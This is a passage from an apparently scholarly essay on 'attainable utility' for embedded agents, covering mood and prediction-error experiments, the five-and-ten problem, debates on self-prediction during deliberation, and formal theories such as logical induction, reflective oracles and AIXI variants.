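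One of the laboratory experiments separated the effect of seeing a gamble's options from the effect of seeing its outcome. On about half the gambles, its 21 participants did not see the outcome, only a message that the game had added it to their total. A good gamble still made them happier, as the TD error predicts if seeing the options is itself news. When they did see the outcome, a given prize made them less happy if the gamble's expected value was higher, which the TD error also predicts.

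The brain scans are weaker evidence for this account. Activity in the ventral striatum, which receives signals from dopamine neurons, correlated with participants' later happiness ratings, but Rutledge and colleagues found no significant evidence that it mediated the effect of events on happiness. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* reviews a later experiment by the same group, in which a drug that raised dopamine levels amplified the effect of prediction errors on happiness. This result supports a causal role for dopamine.

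### Replications and challenges

The basic result has held up in recent work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, gave a similar game to 1,142 people in four groups, one of them patients with affective disorders. In every group, the prediction error had a larger weight than the expected value. People with more depression-specific traits reacted less to prediction errors. Those with more anxiety-specific traits reacted more, though this was clear only when Wang and colleagues pooled the three non-clinical groups. Because two people can be equally surprised by the same prize and feel it to different degrees, the TD error may explain why an event feels good or bad to someone without predicting how strongly they will feel it.

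Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, did not find the effect of expectations on mood. They tested 163 volunteers on a lottery, a general-knowledge quiz and a set of puzzles, and most participants did their tasks twice, two weeks apart. The model that best explained mood in all three tasks used outcomes but not expected value. For the quiz and the puzzles, the researchers had to estimate what participants expected, and poor estimates could hide an effect. In the lottery they could calculate the expected value exactly, and the result was the same. They suggest that their sample may have been too small, or that two changes to the design mattered: participants rated their mood after every trial, and they made an unrelated choice after seeing the outcome and before rating their mood. The lottery also changed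 people's moods only slightly, and the winning model did better than a simple trend over time for just 54% of lottery players.

The TD account can explain this result. When the options appear, the prediction error is the gamble's expected value minus what the player expects from an ordinary trial. When the outcome appears, the error is the prize minus the gamble's expected value. If mood adds up both errors with equal weight, the expected value cancels, leaving the prize minus a constant. The account then predicts that a model with outcomes alone will fit the ratings. But the result does not support the account, because we would expect the same ratings if people simply like winning money.

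An earlier experiment is harder to explain. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people bet on races between two cars. The screen showed the randomly varying number of points that a win by each car was worth, and the players had to learn from experience how often each car won. Their happiness depended on whether their car won and how likely they had thought a win was. A model that also included the points at stake explained the happiness ratings less well. Yet the players were told to collect as many points as possible, and they did use the points when choosing a car. If they wanted points, the number of points should have affected how a win felt. One can reply that they really wanted to predict the races correctly, but an account is hard to prove wrong if we choose the goal after seeing the feelings.

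None of these experiments tests attainable utility directly. The prizes are small, and participants say how happy they are, not whether something is a big deal. The experiments also measure reactions to luck, whereas Maya's surprise on Friday is about her own behaviour. Once a player has chosen a gamble, the prize depends on chance, and the two readings of attainable utility agree about events the agent cannot influence.

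### Dread

Suppose a man knows that he will have a painful operation in five days. The operation is worth −10 to him, and his discount factor is 0.9 per day. The value of his prospects is $-10 \times 0.9^5 = -5.9$ today and will be −9 on the day before the operation. Every TD error is zero because he foresees the whole decline. If he grows more afraid each day, his fear follows the falling value, not the error.

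Turner could answer that dread is not a feeling of impact, and that the man felt the impact when the doctor told him. But on any of the five days, the man would probably say that the operation is a big deal. He seems to be comparing his prospects with what they would be if he were well, which is a different comparison from the one in the TD error.

Dread could also have negative value of its own. Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016) propose in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* that looking forward to a reward has value of its own, and that a prediction error increases this value. If waiting for something bad is unpleasant in the same way, the prediction error from the doctor's news includes the dread to come, and each anxious day afterwards brings only the discomfort the man expected. The errors on those days are again zero, but the dread is now part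 of $r$, and the formula does not explain where it comes from.

Dread can also make people avoid news. Gershman argues that an agent should put off prediction errors it expects to be negative, and cites findings that people at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic tests. Suppose a man's true risk is 50% but he believes it is 20%, and that health is worth 10 to him and illness 0. He values his prospects at 8 when they are really worth 5, so the test will lower his estimate by 3 on average. But by his own beliefs the average error is zero, so he has no reason to avoid the test unless he suspects he is too optimistic. Maya's case is simpler if she measures her prospects by the optimal value, because she can believe both that she could still get 10 and that she probably won't. This gives her a reason not to look at the calendar.

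### Regret

The optimal value matches regret better than the on-policy value does. Suppose Maya had given herself only a 1% chance of replying. Her on-policy value would be 4.06, and missing the deadline would produce an error of −0.06. But she might still lie awake on Friday night thinking that one email would have got her the job. With the optimal value, the error is −6 whatever chance she gave herself of replying.

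The gambling experiments provide little evidence about this. Rutledge and colleagues found that adding the rejected options to their model did not improve it, but people who took the certain amount never learned what the gamble would have paid.

Perhaps people make both comparisons, and feel surprise relative to what they expected and regret relative to what they could have done. An experiment could separate the two by asking people how likely they are to meet a deadline, then asking how they feel once it has passed. Suppose someone with Maya's two jobs at stake misses the deadline. The on-policy error is −1.8 if she forecast a 30% chance of meeting it, and −5.4 if she forecast 90%. The error relative to the optimal value is −6 in both cases.

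## Why an embedded agent has trouble predicting its own decisions

So far, every calculation of Maya's expected utility has started from a forecast, usually 30%, with no explanation of how she should make it. Turner acknowledges the same gap in his theory. In his notes on how people calculate attainable utility, he writes that the theory relies on people having reasonable beliefs about what they will do and how events will affect their later decisions. He adds that no one knows how to formalise this reasoning, so he treats it as a "black box" that somehow supplies the beliefs.

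The gap barely weakens his claim about feelings. People form expectations about their own behavior, and a psychologist can ask Maya for hers and compare them with her reactions without knowing how her mind produced those expectations. But a definition of attainable utility for agents in general has to specify which beliefs are reasonable, and that is hard on either reading of the term when the agent is inside its environment.

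### Two assumptions that fail

Computing the optimal value $V^*(s)$ means comparing policies, which requires treating the environment as a function from policies to returns. An embedded agent has no such function, because its decision is itself an event in the world. To value the alternatives, the agent has to imagine a world in which it decides differently, and it is unclear what else would be different in that world.

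The on-policy value $V^{\pi}(s)$ avoids this comparison because it concerns only the policy the agent actually has. But to calculate it, the agent needs a model of the world in which that policy operates, and that world includes the agent calculating $V^{\pi}$. The agent therefore has to predict its own calculation, the result of which may change what it does.

### The five-and-ten problem

To illustrate the difficulty with alternatives, *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Suppose the agent knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $10. To calculate the expected utility of taking the $5, it needs the probability of each outcome given that act, usually defined as $P(o \mid a) = P(o \text{ and } a)/P(a)$. Since the agent gives taking the $5 a probability of zero, the formula divides zero by zero. The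 agent still takes the right bill, but it can't compare the two options because the expected utility of taking the $5 is undefined.

An agent that decides by searching for proofs can take a $5 bill when it could have taken a $10 bill. This agent knows its own program and knows that it receives the value of whichever bill it takes. It looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get $x$, and if I take the $10, I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5. The argument for this uses the sentence $S$, "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

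1. Suppose that $S$ has a proof. A long enough search will find it, and the agent will take the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of $S$ is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In formal logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of $S$ is true as well.
4. Therefore, if $S$ is provable, it is true. The agent can prove this itself, because the steps so far use only its program and the rules of the world.
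5. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$.
6. So $S$ is provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical error, because "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true whenever the agent does not take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof and note that the agent cannot escape it by learning or thinking more. The agent calculates that its optimal value and expected utility are both 5, so its shortfall is zero. An onlooker would put the optimal value at 10 and the shortfall at 5. The agent therefore cannot detect its own loss, even though the optimal reading is meant to measure what an agent loses by choosing badly.

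The set-up favours the $5 slightly, because the agent takes the $10 only when its search fails. To treat the bills alike, the agent can look for short proofs first and act on the first one that compares the bills. It then takes the $10, because the correct proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the world is harder to predict. For example, if the world pays the same amounts through a complicated procedure, the correct proof has to include the steps of that procedure, but a spurious proof can omit them.

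Adding a little uncertainty often does not help either. Suppose a robot takes the left-hand road, worth 6, unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. If damaged, it takes the right-hand road, which is worth 10 to a working robot, but it crashes, which is worth −100. The probability of going right is now above zero, so the robot can calculate the expected utility of going right, but the result is −100 because only a damaged robot goes that way. The robot therefore keeps going left, even though it would get 10 by going right undamaged.

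Another remedy is for the agent to try every action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, and learn from the results. This works for many repeated choices, but an unpredictable act can have different consequences from the same act done habitually. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a man applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read his character perfectly. A random theft might go unpunished as a freak event, so random trials could teach him that stealing is safe, even though a settled disposition to steal would cost him the job. Random trials also don't help an agent that faces a choice only once.

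People have no trouble taking the $10. A woman who knows she will take it may make the absurd prediction that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still sees that $5 is less. Demski and Garrabrant infer that human decision-making involves something that nobody yet understands. The problem also looks easy to anyone who describes it from outside, because the description already separates the agent from the rest of the world. The calculations for Maya made the same separation by giving replying a value of 10 however unlikely she was to reply.

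### A model smaller than the world

An embedded agent stores its model of the world in its own memory, which is part of that world. A fully detailed model would have to include the whole agent, including the model itself, so it would have to be as big as the agent. A program can contain a full copy of its own instructions, as in the five-and-ten problem, but it can know those instructions without knowing what they will produce. If the agent tries to find out by running a copy of itself, the copy will run another copy, and so on forever.

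An embedded agent therefore has to use models that leave things out, which undermines the usual case for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and shifts its confidence towards those that predict well. Its beliefs will normally improve if the true hypothesis is on the list. Demski and Garrabrant warn that otherwise its beliefs can swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of averages, which include expected utility, can be badly wrong.

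For example, suppose Maya gets a similar offer every year and considers only two models of herself. In one she replies 75% of the time, and in the other 25%. Her actual chance of replying is 50% each year. Starting from even odds, every reply triples the odds she gives the more reliable model, and every missed deadline divides them by three. Once her replies outnumber her misses by six, her odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the reliable model, and she values her prospects at about 8.5. Sooner or later her misses will outnumber her replies, and her estimate will fall towards 5.5. It never settles on the correct value of 7.

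Maya could fix this by adding a third model. An embedded agent cannot always do so, because a complete model of itself and its surroundings would be too large for it to hold. In practice, people use coarse models. Maya thinks of herself as someone who puts things off, not as a network of neurons, and her forecast may be good enough. But standard probability theory does not satisfactorily explain how a coarse model should relate to a detailed one, or what to do when the two conflict.

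An ideal reasoner that knew its own program and all the program's inputs would also know what it was going to do. This would make its on-policy value easier to calculate, but every alternative would have a probability of zero, so the formula for the value of those alternatives would again divide by zero.

### Trusting a more capable self

An agent also has trouble predicting its decisions in a long plan, because it may know more at the end of the plan than it did at the start. A medical student who wonders how much good she could do in twenty years cannot list the treatments she will choose, because she does not yet have the knowledge to choose them. She has to trust that her later choices will serve her goals without being able to predict them. Demski and Garrabrant call this Vingean reflection, and their example is a driver who plans a route to a new city but not every step he will take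 there. Standard theory does not account for such trust, because an ideal reasoner that knows its later acts will be rational also knows exactly which acts they will be.

The optimal reading has this problem even when it includes only policies a person can work out. If the student counts only the treatments she could choose today, she values her prospects as if she would never learn anything. She can add the policy "study, then do whatever seems best", but its value depends on judgements she cannot yet make.

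An agent with a consistent proof system cannot prove its later self trustworthy if the later self will act on whatever it can prove in that same system. To justify relying on its later self, the agent would have to show that every provable sentence is true. But by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" for every sentence can prove every sentence, including "0 = 1", and is therefore inconsistent.

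An agent that trusts its later self without grounds can remain consistent, but it may put things off forever. Suppose the company told Maya that its offer would never expire. On any day, replying would have an action value of 10, and so would waiting, since the best thing to do after waiting is to reply the next day. She could wait every day of her life, always choosing an action with the highest possible value, and never get the job. This could happen even if she weren't impatient like the man who avoids the dentist. Her real deadline removes the problem, because waiting on Friday night is worth only 4.

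In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant reported that known results about such trust covered only limited kinds of agents, such as those that accept any outcome above a threshold.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

An agent may also act on its forecast of itself. Suppose that replying takes Maya a whole evening, and that she keeps Thursday free only if she thinks she is at least as likely to reply as not. If she keeps it free, she replies. If she does not, other things fill the evening and she misses the deadline. Let $f(p)$ be her actual chance of replying when her forecast is $p$. Then

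$$f(p) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \\ 0 & \text{if } p < \tfrac{1}{2}. \end{cases}$$

A forecast $p$ is correct if $f(p) = p$, which holds only when $p$ is 0 or 1. On the predictive reading, Maya's attainable utility is 4 if she is sure she will not reply and 10 if she is sure she will. Both estimates are accurate, even though the jobs, the employer and her habits are the same in either case.

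If Maya starts from her usual 30%, she can see that she will not keep the evening free, so she lowers her forecast to 0. If she had started from 60%, she would have raised it to 1. A friend who assures her that she will reply can therefore add 6 to her attainable utility and be right, but a friend who assures her that she won't will also be right. *Embedded Agency* points out that a good predictor can control an agent by choosing which self-confirming prediction to announce. The agent has some control too, because how it responds to predictions determines which ones can come true. If Maya made it a rule to keep Thursday free whatever she expected, only a forecast of 1 would be correct.

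Suppose instead that confidence makes her complacent, so that she replies only if she thinks the chance that she will is below 50%. Then no forecast is correct. The table compares the two cases.

| Maya's forecast | Her estimate of her prospects | What she gets if she needs confidence | What she gets if confidence makes her complacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 30% | 5.8 | 4 | 10 |
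| 50% | 7 | 10 | 4 |
| 90% | 9.4 | 10 | 4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 4 |

The complacent Maya cannot improve her forecast by revising it. If she is sure she will not reply, she replies, and if she notices this and becomes sure she will reply, she does not. Demski and Garrabrant compare such situations to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

A friend who knows that her forecast is 30% can still be certain she will reply, as long as he does not tell her his prediction. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the claim that one cannot always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent and its situation and no randomness in how it decides. The example of the complacent Maya supports this claim only for predictions that she learns about before she acts.

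The sudden switch at 50% is why no forecast is correct. If her chance of replying fell smoothly as her confidence rose, with $f(p) = 1 - p$, a forecast of 50% would be correct and her prospects would be worth 7. Any continuous $f$ has at least one correct forecast, because its graph must meet the line $f(p) = p$ somewhere between 0 and 1. Some formal theories use this fact by letting agents randomise.

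Her optimal value is 10 in every row, because she can reply no matter what she forecasts. This makes the optimal reading more stable than the predictive one, as long as she can tell what a reply would bring her even when she isn't going to send it. The agent in the five-and-ten problem could not tell what it would get from an action it wasn't going to take.

### Deciding and predicting

Perhaps Maya should not try to predict her reply while she is deciding whether to send it. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) describes a man who expects to gamble away a windfall. He agrees that the money has better uses, but says he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. Even if his evidence is good, his attitude seems wrong, because he is speculating about his own conduct when it is his to decide.

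Some philosophers go further and say that people should not assign any probability to an act while deliberating about it. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. Wolfgang Spohn, its other main defender, wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities for things under one's own control. If they are right, Maya has no expected utility of the kind defined earlier while she is deliberating, because calculating it requires a probability for each policy she might follow.

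Spohn's simplest argument is that these probabilities are useless for making a decision. People choose the act they like best, however likely they are to choose it. Replying is worth 10 to Maya and not replying is worth 4, and the 30% does not affect the comparison.

#### Bets on one's own acts

Spohn and Levi also argue from betting. A common way to measure people's probability for an event is to divide the highest price they would pay for a bet on it by the prize. If Maya thought snow on Friday was 30% likely, she would pay up to 3 for a bet that pays 10 if it snows. Suppose someone offers her a bet that pays 10 if she replies. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reasons that an agent in her position can buy the bet and also do the act. Buying the bet at price $C$ and replying is worth $10 + 10 - C$ to Maya, which is at least as good as replying without the bet for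 any price up to 10. Her betting rate, the highest price divided by the prize, is therefore 1, and if betting rates are probabilities, she must be certain that she will reply.

Levi also holds that an act is not an option for someone who is certain of not doing it. Not replying would then stop being one of Maya's options. The only options left would be those a rational agent might choose, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. To avoid this result, Levi rejects the probabilities. He calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" during deliberation, though he does not think that having them is incoherent.

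Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, objects that people can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but he should not accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, if Maya doubts that she will reply, she should not pay 10 for a bet that pays at most 10. Levi answers that if an agent really has the option of both buying the bet and replying, she has no room for such doubts, and that an agent who has them is predicting and not deliberating.

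The disagreement between Levi and Rabinowicz is close to the dispute about Professor Procrastinate. Levi judges the bet as part of the best course of action open to the agent, as a possibilist would, while Rabinowicz judges it by what the agent would probably do after buying it, as an actualist would.

Rabinowicz accepts that ordinary bets cannot measure a probability like Maya's, because a large prize would give her a new reason to reply and so change the probability. He concludes that probabilities and betting rates can differ. He also describes an arrangement that would not affect her motives. Maya is asked to promise to either buy or sell a bet on her reply at a fixed price. The other party chooses which, and she has no idea what they will choose. Suppose the prize is 10 and the price is 4. By her own forecast, buying the bet would lose her 1 on average and selling it would gain her 1.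 If she judges the promise by the worse of the two, she refuses. At a price of 3, both are worth 0 and she accepts, which reveals that her probability is 30%. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so ignorant of what the other party will want.

He also thinks that probabilities for one's own acts can help identify which options are worth thinking about and explain why some decisions will not settle. In the Death in Damascus puzzle, a man knows that Death will be waiting in whichever city Death has predicted he will visit. As he leans towards Damascus, he comes to expect Death there and starts to prefer Aleppo. He then expects Death in Aleppo, so his preference keeps changing as he updates his forecast of his own choice.

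#### Vanishing probabilities

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) replies to Spohn that he does not find such probabilities absurd. He points out that Levi's view makes them disappear for no apparent reason. A diner may think in the afternoon that she is 50% likely to order red wine. On Levi's view, that probability vanishes when she starts to deliberate in the evening, though she has learned nothing that counts against it. Other probabilities would vanish with it. If Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he cannot have a probability for her worrying either.

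In one of his examples, which is much like Maya's, someone is taking a long time to decide between jobs at two universities. One of the deans then raises the salary offer by $10,000. It seems natural for this person to think they are now more likely to take that job, even though they are still deliberating. On the predictive reading, the higher offer could then improve their prospects both because the job is better and because they are more likely to take it.

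Joyce (2002) argues in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory* that any plausible account of human agency and freedom must let people have beliefs about their own acts while deliberating, though these beliefs do not help to justify the acts. Joyce (2007) adds in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that such beliefs are closely tied to the immediate causes of the acts. People can therefore create new evidence about what they will do as they deliberate, and in this sense are free to believe what they want about it.

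Joyce's point could help Maya when she needs confidence. If she decides on Thursday evening to reply at once, that decision is better evidence of what she will do than her record of missed deadlines. A resolution on Monday to reply on Friday is weaker evidence, because she has probably broken many like it. The point can't help the complacent Maya forecast correctly, since whatever she chooses to believe will be false.

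#### What remains of the dispute

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think that much of the disagreement is about words. They compare a deliberating agent to a detective who was 75% sure that the butler did it, but has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. Reporting that she is 75% sure would be misleading, because she is between opinions. One can still call 75% her probability, but she is no longer relying on it. On this view, the gap in probability that worries Hájek is an ordinary result of taking time to think.

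Liu and Price also defend a part of Levi's thesis that does not depend on how fast people think. If you ask a man whether he believes it is raining, he normally considers whether it is raining, not his own state of mind. Similarly, if you ask him what he will do while he is still deciding, he normally considers what to do. Liu and Price imagine the owner of a guesthouse who asks a guest at breakfast whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast the next day. He can decide about this morning and make a forecast about tomorrow. But if she asks whether he expects to order toast this morning, she is in effect asking again whether he wants some.

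In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi mostly agree. Joyce counts partly formed intentions as a kind of belief and Levi does not, but Joyce also thinks that a deliberating agent can legitimately ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. Levi's ban on predicting one's own choices while deliberating applies only to present choices. He allows people to predict their own later choices just as they predict those of others, though Spohn seems to have considered extending the ban to these too.

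If Liu and Price are right, Maya can have an expected utility of 5.8 on Monday, when she wonders what she will do on Friday, but not while she is deciding whether to send the reply. While she is deciding, the quantity between the two readings, $\max_a Q^{\pi}(b,a)$, fits better because it assigns no probabilities to her present acts. Levi could accept this because he thinks a decision requires only the probability of each consequence given an act.

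But this quantity still includes the values of acts the agent will not do, so the five-and-ten problem remains. The agent that takes the $5 wrongly concludes that the $10 would bring it nothing, and it does so without starting from a probability for its own act. Banning self-prediction does not settle what it should conclude instead. The ban would also be hard to impose on an agent that knows its own program, since that knowledge may logically imply the forbidden prediction.

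## Formal theories of agents that predict themselves

Defining attainable utility for embedded agents would take a theory that meets three requirements, and no existing theory meets them all. First, an agent's forecasts of its own acts must remain correct after it makes them. Second, the theory must give sensible values to the acts the agent will not take, because the optimal reading compares them with the act it does take. Third, some procedure must be able to do the calculation, at least approximately.

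### Desirability without worlds

Expected utility usually starts from complete outcomes and a utility for each. A decision theory that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s starts from propositions. Every proposition the agent thinks possible has a probability $P$ and a desirability $U$, which is how well the agent would expect things to go if it learned that the proposition was true. Propositions about the agent's own acts have both, contrary to what Levi and Spohn recommend. The desirabilities only have to fit together. For any propositions $E$ and $A$,

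$$U(E) = \frac{P(E \wedge A)\,U(E \wedge A) + P(E \wedge \neg A)\,U(E \wedge \neg A)}{P(E)}.$$

If $E$ is everything Maya already believes and $A$ is the proposition that she replies by Friday, the formula gives her an expected utility of 5.8. Attainable utility is therefore the desirability of what the agent already believes on the predictive reading, and the desirability of its best act on the optimal reading.

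The formula relates desirabilities only to one another, so an agent can use it without assigning a utility to every complete state of the universe. This suits an agent that is smaller than its world. Maya can value "I get the new job" without specifying the position of every atom, and someone can care about love without first defining it in terms of particles.

The theory also changes how Maya values waiting when the offer never expires. Judged by its optimal value, waiting always looked as good as replying. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/4 to replying on the first day, 1/8 to replying on the second, and so on, halving each day, which leaves 1/2 for never replying. Her prospects are then worth 7. If she lets the first day pass, the probability that she will ever reply falls to 1/3 and her prospects fall to 6. After another day they fall to 5.2. On the first day, waiting has a desirability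 of 6 and replying has 10, so she replies. But then her forecast of 1/4 for that day was wrong. If she corrects it and becomes certain that she will reply that day, waiting has a probability of zero and the formula leaves its desirability undefined.

Her desirabilities in this example are simple fractions, but no program could compute her utility from a record of her days, because a hundred days of silence do not show whether she will reply later. But desirabilities are not always computable. Suppose someone picks a program at random, and Maya will reply on the day whose number matches the number of steps the program takes to finish. The probability of any finite record can still be calculated, but the chance that she ever replies is now the chance that a random program eventually stops, which no program can compute.

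Coherence is also a weak requirement. The robot that values the right-hand road at −100, because only a damaged robot goes that way, is coherent. Maya is also coherent if she gives herself a 30% chance of replying when the true chance is 80%. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory is well suited to stating both readings of attainable utility, but the probabilities and utilities have to come from outside the theory.

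### Prices for unproved sentences

Logical induction, a theory from 2016, describes how an agent's beliefs can become consistent with each other as it computes. In the theory, the agent's probabilities are prices in a market where the traders are computer programs. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence proves true and nothing if it proves false, and its price is the agent's probability for the sentence. The agent must set prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from a limited stake. For example, if the prices of a sentence and its negation added up to 0.9 every day, a trader could buy both and gain 0.1 each time, so the agent cannot keep such prices forever. The mathematician with a year to prove her conjecture can assign a 5% probability to success, even though an ideal reasoner would already have the proof.

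The complacent Maya, who replies only if she thinks she probably won't, is less of a problem for such an agent. Suppose she gets an offer every day and replies whenever that day's price of "Maya replies today" is below 1/2. If the price stayed clearly below 1/2, she would reply every time, and traders would profit by buying. If it stayed clearly above, she would never reply, and they would profit by selling. The price, which is her forecast, therefore has to approach 1/2 in the long run, which makes her prospects worth 7. Whether she replies on a given day still depends on which side of 1/2 the price falls, but traders can't exploit this because the market's rules prevent them from reacting to arbitrarily small differences in price.

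Logical induction also gives an agent grounds to trust its later judgement. If the agent supposes that next year it will assign a sentence a probability above 0.9, then on that supposition it now assigns the sentence a probability of at least about 0.9. The medical student needed this kind of trust, because she could not list the treatments she would one day choose. Löb's theorem does not rule out such trust, because it is approximate and concerns probabilities rather than proofs.

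The theory does not explain how an agent should choose between actions. An agent could run a market in bets on what happens if it takes the $5 bill, but if it takes the $10 bill instead, the market can only refund those bets. Nobody loses money by betting at a bad price, so nothing corrects it. A program can calculate the prices, but the known method is far too slow to use. The guarantees also concern the long run, so they provide little assurance about the prices on any particular day.

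### Where the agent ends

All these calculations take the agent's list of acts as given. Cartesian frames describe such lists without fixing in advance where the agent stops and the world begins. A frame is a table whose rows are the agent's possible choices, whose columns are the ways everything else could be, and whose cells are the resulting worlds. One can divide the same set of worlds into agent and environment in several ways.

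Professor Procrastinate is a good example. If the rows are whole plans, one of them is "accept and write the review", and the best row is worth 10. If the rows are only his possible answers today, whether he later writes belongs in the columns:

| Today's answer | He would write | He would not write |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | 0 |
| Decline | 4 | 4 |

Possibilists use the division into plans, and actualists use the division into answers. A frame makes this difference exact but assigns no probabilities to its columns. It therefore cannot be used to calculate that accepting is worth 2 if the professor has a 20% chance of writing, or to decide which division he should use to work out what he can attain.

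### A forecast of one half

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions, including some that no program could settle. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. When asked whether a program will output 1 with a probability greater than $p$, it must say yes if the probability is greater and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the reason for this exception with a program that asks the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite.

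The complacent Maya is such a program. Suppose she asks whether her chance of replying is greater than 1/2, and replies only if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, she would never reply, and if it always answered no, she would certainly reply, so the answer would be wrong in both cases. The only consistent possibility is that her chance is exactly 1/2 and the oracle answers yes half the time. Her forecast is then 0.5, and her prospects are again worth 7. Her optimal value is still 10, so she falls 3 short even with a correct forecast.

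Before, no forecast was correct for her because she acted on the number itself. Now she acts on a yes-or-no answer, which can be random when her chance equals the threshold. She can learn that her chance lies between 0.499 and 0.501 by asking about other thresholds, but no finite series of questions will tell her that it is exactly 0.5, so she can never defy the number.

The 0.5 comes from Maya's threshold, not from ignorance. If she became complacent only when the forecast was above 80%, the oracle would answer yes a fifth of the time, she would reply the other four fifths, and her prospects would be worth 8.8.

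In the case where Maya needs confidence, consistency does not determine a single forecast. If she replies only when the oracle says yes, the oracle can always say yes or always no, which gives the two correct forecasts she had before. It can also answer by tossing a fair coin, which makes a forecast of 0.5 correct too.

The forecast is also arbitrary when a program might never finish. Suppose a program in Maya's place replies with probability 0.3, declines with probability 0.3, and runs forever with probability 0.4. The oracle may assign any probability from 0.3 to 0.7 to the program replying, so the value of the program's prospects could be anything from 5.8 to 8.2.

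Reflective oracles exist as mathematical objects, but a program can only approach one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that at least one is limit-computable. This means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but without any indication that it has settled.

### AIXI and worlds that contain it

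Much of the work on learning agents starts from AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. AIXI gives weight to every environment that a program could simulate, with more weight for shorter programs, and chooses the best policy for the resulting mixture. *Embedded Agency* uses it as a model of Alexei, the player who sits outside his game. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. It therefore has no correct model of itself, like Maya when both of her models of herself were wrong.

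A Bayesian learner has a "grain of truth", in game theorists' terms, if its list of hypotheses includes the true one and gives it some weight, however small. Its predictions then converge on the right ones. Meulemans and colleagues explain why it is hard to get this guarantee by adding the missing hypothesis when agents model each other. If Ann adds Bob's policy to her list, her own best policy may change. Bob's list may then lack her new policy, and if he adds it, his best policy may change too. The list therefore has to be rich enough from the start to include the agents that reason with it.

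A reflective oracle allows an agent's list of hypotheses to include the agent itself. The hypotheses are programs that can consult the oracle, and an agent like AIXI, given the oracle, is one of those programs. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built an agent this way in 2015, known as reflective AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach excellent and perhaps underrated. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it would conclude about an opportunity to improve itself.

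Wyeth and Hutter also studied a simpler repair, which they call joint AIXI. It applies AIXI's method of prediction to the whole record of actions and observations, as if one program had produced both. Others had usually assumed that this would fail, but they had not proved it. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can fail even in a very simple world, where every observation repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the total probability that the predictor gives to the correct observations shrinks towards zero as the record grows, although a person would see the pattern at once.

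The proof covers less than the paper's title suggests, because it assumes worst-case actions that no program could generate and that joint AIXI may never choose. A small adjustment, normalising the predictor, also removes the failure. The original predictor reserves some probability for the record stopping, and normalising shares that probability among the possible observations in proportion. For example, if the predictor gives 0.6 to one observation, 0.2 to another and 0.2 to no further observation, normalising changes the first two to 0.75 and 0.25. The normalised predictor learns every deterministic environment, whatever the agent does. It is still an open problem whether it also learns environments that involve chance, and how joint AIXI behaves when it chooses its own actions.

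### Planning one step ahead

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts its own behaviour as well as its environment's. It has a mixture of possible policies, $\zeta$, and a separate mixture of possible environments, $\xi$. Its past actions shift the weights on the policies, and its observations shift the weights on the environments. After a history $h$, it chooses

$$a \in \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a),$$

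the action with the highest value if its forecast of its later behaviour is right. This is the sophisticated chooser's quantity, $\max_a Q^{\pi}(b,a)$, with a learned forecast in place of the policy $\pi$. The agent never plans more than one step ahead, but the forecast improves with experience. Once it has learned that the agent plans one step ahead, one more step of planning on top of it amounts to two, and so on.

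Suppose a Self-AIXI agent takes over from Professor Procrastinate and inherits his record of one written review out of five. If it expects to behave as he did, accepting is worth 2 and declining 4, so it declines. If it accepted, it would write the review, because writing would then be worth 10 and not writing 0. But it never accepts, so it never learns this. An agent that planned two steps ahead would see that it could accept and then write, and would accept at once.

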